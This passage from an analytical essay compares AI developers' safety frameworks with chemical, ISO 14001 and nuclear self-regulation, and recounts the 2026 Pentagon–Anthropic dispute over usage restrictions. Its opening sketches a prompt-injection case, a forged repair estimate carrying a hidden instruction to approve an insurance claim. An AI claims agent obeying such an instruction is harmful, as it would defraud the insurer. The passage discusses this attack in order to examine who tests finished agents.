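The argument fails for dangers that arise only when the insurer connects the model to its own systems. A fraudster might submit a repair estimate with a hidden instruction to approve the claim. Anthropic can train Claude to resist such tricks, but it does not control whether the insurer's agent can send $50,000 without approval. Its usage policy makes customers responsible for what their agents do through tools and connected systems. The insurer may also lose its inherited safeguards if it switches to a modified open-weight model to save money.

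Each party may also assume that someone else has checked the agent. The model provider tests the model, a software company turns it into a claims agent, and the insurer deploys it. The software company may point to the provider's system card, and the insurer may accept the software company's certificate, so it is possible that nobody has tested the finished agent with a forged repair estimate.

A rough calculation shows how much protection this can remove. Suppose each of the three would catch 80% of faults if it tested the finished agent, and that their misses are independent. Of 1,000 faults, the first would miss 200, the second would miss 40 of those, and the third would miss 8 of the 40. If two of them rely on the third's results instead of testing, 200 faults get through. If all three rely on tests of the model alone, every fault that appears only in the finished agent gets through.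 In practice the tests would tend to miss the same faults, so three checks would catch fewer than this, but the gap would still be large.

Clear contracts don't solve this problem by themselves. OpenAI's agreement clearly requires the customer to evaluate the output, but signing it doesn't prove that the customer did so. The insurer should record who tested each safeguard on the finished product, when they tested it and what happened. Borrowing this practice from the leading developers would be more useful than borrowing the wording of their frameworks.

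### The Pentagon rejects Anthropic's terms

Most enterprises accept a provider's usage policy because they can't negotiate it and don't want to do what it forbids. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was an exception. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Biddle 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

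The dispute began with a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in January 2026. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the memo told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. The memo also called for models free of usage-policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

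In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that Anthropic would not remove its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine commercially available records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models were too unreliable. He supported partly autonomous weapons and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical later.

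These restrictions are usage rules rather than capability thresholds from a safety framework, but the dispute tested whether a developer could keep any safety term that an important customer disliked. Hegseth announced on 27 February that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had never given an American company. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon.

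### What OpenAI and the others accepted

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company shares Anthropic's two red lines and has a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The contract wording OpenAI published is narrower than those red lines.

| OpenAI's red line | What the published contract wording rules out |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
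| No directing autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | Taking over such decisions where the same rules require a person's approval |

If Pentagon policy allowed a weapon to operate without human control, the second restriction, as written, would not apply. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Tillipman points out that outsiders can't check this without the full contract. In her view, the main difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce, whereas OpenAI tied its limits to rules that the government interprets.

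OpenAI's better argument rests on its technical safeguards. It runs the model only in the cloud, controls its own filters and has staff with security clearances involved, so it may be able to block a forbidden use before it happens, while a contract usually offers a remedy only afterwards. Tillipman agrees that these safeguards may be the most meaningful protection on paper, but asks which would prevail if a filter blocked something the contract allowed. Running a model in the cloud also doesn't keep it out of targeting. According to press reports she cites, Claude was generating proposed targets in the Iran campaign through another company's system.

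Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's stand influenced the deal. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and some users boycotted OpenAI. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that ruled out tracking Americans with commercially acquired personal data, the loophole Amodei had described four days earlier. Pressure from staff and consumers thus helped get part of Anthropic's position into OpenAI's contract, while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for holding that position.

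Less is known about the terms other companies accepted. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for "lawful operational use" on classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* adds Oracle to the list and says the others presumably accepted OpenAI's terms. One company's agreement called for human oversight of autonomous missions and respect for civil liberties, according to a source quoted in Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). The company's name was not public, so it may have been OpenAI.

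The Pentagon also sought to change how a model behaved. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that contract papers released in September showed the Pentagon had wanted "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (Direct Message News, 2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the phrase was not in the final signed contract. Even if OpenAI refused that wording, the request shows that a powerful customer may not accept a provider's safeguards as they are.

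### Can a customer punish a supplier for its terms?

Courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's two supply risk designations of Anthropic because each rests on a different law. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her as saying that the department could still choose its own AI vendor.

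On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this law did not require malicious intent. It accepted the Pentagon's concern that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would breach its terms.

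The Pentagon's concern is reasonable when it comes to its own purchases. A commander needs to know in advance whether a tool will work, and, as Amodei accepted, elected governments have a better claim than companies to make military decisions. But the department could have met that need by buying from another supplier. The designation goes further because it can require other companies to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns contractors that they may have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products. A supplier that insists on a safety term can therefore lose customers who had no objection to it.

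In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained on television that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic's public usage policy does forbid both, but it lets the company agree to different terms with government customers, and in February Amodei had asked the Pentagon to accept only two restrictions.

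## What made copied commitments hold in other industries?

Chemical companies made voluntary safety promises decades before AI developers wrote frameworks. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 the industry's American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. According to Nash, trade associations impose such codes only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

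The Responsible Care code spread quickly. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that by 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions, and other sectors, including electricity, had based programmes on it. Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash, in *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs*, found that a country was more likely to adopt the code if others within about 500 miles had done so. It is much less clear that the code made chemical plants cleaner.

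### A code without penalties

The American code contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify pollution levels. For example, a company had to keep reducing waste, but could do so by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year, and the association expelled none of them for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the code using a public register to which American factories must report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. To account for how dangerous each chemical is, they weighted it by the size of spill that triggers emergency reporting. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then compared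 each plant's total with the amount expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly afterwards. That difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test, which relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme didn't help members cut emissions faster, but weak evidence that it did harm.

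The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the code look like a success. Lenox credited most of the industry's progress to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Non-members improved faster after 1990 than they had before, while members kept roughly to their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned activists' attention to the companies outside it.

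Responsible Care did seem to help the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one chemical company's accident harmed other companies more after a major crisis, and less once the programme existed. A code can evidently protect an industry's reputation without cutting pollution any faster.

### Who joins a code that expels nobody?

A code that protects its members' reputations is most attractive to companies with something to hide. Economists call this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where the people most likely to make a claim are the keenest to buy a policy. Suppose that joining costs a company 1 in paperwork, and that the protection is worth 3 to a heavy polluter that fears lawsuits but only 0.5 to a clean company. Only the polluter joins. If the association caught and expelled four out of five polluters before they benefited,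 the polluter's expected benefit would fall to 0.6, less than the cost of joining, and it would stay out. Membership would then be better evidence of a company's conduct, which might make it worth the paperwork for clean companies.

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes how Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes, covering more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Heavier polluters were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided disproportionately attracting heavier polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Lenox and Nash only speculate that expulsion made the difference, and with only four programmes, something else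 could explain it.

The Seoul commitments resemble Responsible Care in this respect, since companies that never published the framework they promised can still call themselves signatories.

### When the auditors arrived

The chemical industry eventually tightened its code. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the industry's association announced a redesign in 2002 and made outside certification compulsory in 2005. Independent auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants by the end of 2007, and members had to renew their certificates every three years.

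This was much the sort of change that critics had wanted, but researchers have struggled to find any benefit from it. Vidovic and colleagues reported in a 2013 draft that certification had lowered emissions. In the published version (2019), they compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either. These studies could have missed a small improvement, but they give little support to the idea that an audit alone is enough.

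The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing safety and pollution and could show progress, but they did not require it to meet any particular level of emissions, which may explain the result. Government rules had also expanded, from covering 13% of the activities in the original programme in 1988 to 75% by 2002, so there was less left for a voluntary audit to improve.

The best evidence in the programme's favour comes from the years before certification. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The code may have reduced accidents but not routine emissions because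 an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. Members therefore had a selfish reason to follow the code's advice on accidents, even without being forced to.

### How buyers spread ISO 14001

ISO 14001, launched in 1996, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. A certified plant must have an environmental policy, targets, people responsible for meeting them and a way to correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard lets the company choose its targets. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) estimates the initial cost at between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per plant.

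Many companies paid for ISO 14001 certification because their customers wanted it. Ford, for example, required it of its suppliers. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged adoption when a country's main export markets had already adopted the standard. Critics of globalisation had expected trade to lower environmental standards. Liston-Heyes and Heyes, in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, reviewed the research and found that journals had favoured positive results, but that exporting still encouraged certification after they corrected for this bias.

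Pressure from foreign buyers and investors does not work everywhere. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, which covers 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, found that it pushed companies towards certification only in countries with poor regulation, as measured by corruption. A buyer who trusts the local inspectors presumably has less need for a certificate. The benefit of certification may also be limited to entering export markets. Blyde (2025) found that certified companies in Ecuador were more likely to start exporting, but certification did not increase how much they exported.

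On balance, certified companies do seem to behave better. Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American plants and found that certified ones spent less time in breach of environmental law than they otherwise would have. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) examined 512 multinationals between 2013 and 2022. Its estimates imply that a company with all its plants certified would use about 16% less energy per unit of output than the same company with none, though the margin of error is wide.

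The same paper lists 16 earlier studies that measured environmental results directly. Eight found an improvement, six found no significant effect, and two were mixed. Four of the six compared averages in small samples and could easily have missed a real effect, but another covered 7,899 American facilities. *ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020) pooled 53 studies of ISO 14001 and EMAS, a similar European scheme. It found a positive effect overall, and a stronger one at companies whose certification was more mature.

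ISO 14001 seems to work while Responsible Care's certification does not, even though the chemical industry modelled its certification on ISO 14001. One likely reason is that most ISO 14001 companies chose to be audited, often to please a customer, whereas chemical companies had to accept an audit to stay in their trade association. A company audited against its will can pass by improving only its paperwork. If this explanation is right, the compulsory audits now planned for AI may achieve less than ISO 14001's results suggest.

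### Can anyone audit a disaster that hasn't happened?

These cases suggest three conditions that help a copied commitment last: an outside audit of results, a penalty for failure, and buyers who can tell members from non-members. An audit of results is the hardest to arrange in AI. King and Lenox could measure chemical companies' pollution, such as the pounds of arsenic they released. They chose not to judge companies by their accidents because accidents are too rare to reveal much about any one company, and AI catastrophes should be far rarer than chemical spills.

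Suppose a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. Ten careless developers would have about a 37% chance of getting through a decade without a catastrophe, and ten careful ones would have about a 90% chance. A clean record over ten years would therefore be poor evidence that an industry was careful, and a single developer's record would provide almost no evidence.

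Auditors would have to measure more frequent events, such as how often testers get past a model's filters or how long an intruder can stay in the company's network unnoticed. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers procedures instead, much as the chemical audits did. AI also lacks a public register in which every developer reports the same measurements. California's incident reports are a start, but a developer that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. King and Lenox likewise worried that Responsible Care members might look dirtier in the data only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

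Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group, because nearly every leading AI developer has signed some kind of commitment. King and Lenox had more than a thousand companies outside the programme.

### Penalties among a handful of rivals

Trade associations have few penalties. Lenox points out that fines would probably raise antitrust concerns, and that a member who dislikes a punishment can leave. The main penalty left is expulsion. A textile association can expel one small mill and carry on much as before, but an AI association that expelled one of the few leading developers would leave some of the most dangerous models outside its rules.

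The American nuclear industry offers a better model. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's finding that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which plant operators run, was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had even fewer members than Responsible Care, and a regulator supported it. It twice showed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

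Having few leading companies should help in AI too, because each would bear much of the damage to the industry's reputation from a rival's accident and so has a reason to care about the rival's safety. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, while AI developers compete fiercely and are unlikely to discipline one another without outside help. The planned standards body, SAFA, could report failed audits to the EU's AI Office, which can impose substantial fines.

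A strict body might also have trouble attracting members. Coglianese and Nash found in *Government Clubs* that the government-run voluntary programmes offering the most relief from regulation tend to have the fewest members. Meta may well stay out, and the industry is so small that one or two absences would leave much of it uncovered.

### Buyers with little choice

Ford gained little directly from cleaner air around a supplier's factory, but it still asked suppliers for ISO 14001 certificates. Companies that buy AI could likewise ask for proof of safeguards against biological weapons, even though few of them expect to suffer such an attack. But they would need something as simple to request as an ISO certificate, and the AI certificates now on offer mostly cover other risks.

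Buyers also need an alternative supplier. A carmaker can usually replace a maker of door handles, but a company that wants the most capable model has perhaps three developers to choose from. The largest customers could still have some influence, as the Pentagon showed when it used its influence against a supplier's restrictions. People who download an open-weight model may never deal with its developer, so the developer loses no sale by lacking a certificate.

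If AI follows the pattern of ISO 14001, certificates would be most valuable to a developer when foreign customers don't trust its home regulator. A Chinese developer trying to sell to European banks, for example, might gain more from an outside audit than Google would.

### A standard that keeps changing

ISO 14001 has needed little change compared with AI safety policies. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), from Estonia's standards body EVS, announced an updated edition in April, thirty years after the first. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions in less than three years. ISO 14001 has lasted partly because it doesn't set pollution limits. An AI standard could likewise specify how a company sets its thresholds without specifying the thresholds, but then a company with very weak thresholds could pass.

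It is probably better to keep common thresholds and revise them often. Andrew King notes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes have forums where members can negotiate new rules. An AI forum would need outsiders with votes, since developers under commercial pressure might otherwise use each revision to loosen the rules together. Its rules would also have to require more than the law does. Responsible Care lost support once regulation had caught up with it, and the same could happen to voluntary frameworks that contain no more than California already requires.

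AI certificates would also have to expire much sooner. If an auditor had given Anthropic's first policy a three-year certificate in September 2023, it would have remained valid for almost seven months after the company dropped its pause commitment. An AI certificate should name the model and the version of the framework that the auditor examined, and lapse when the developer replaces either one.
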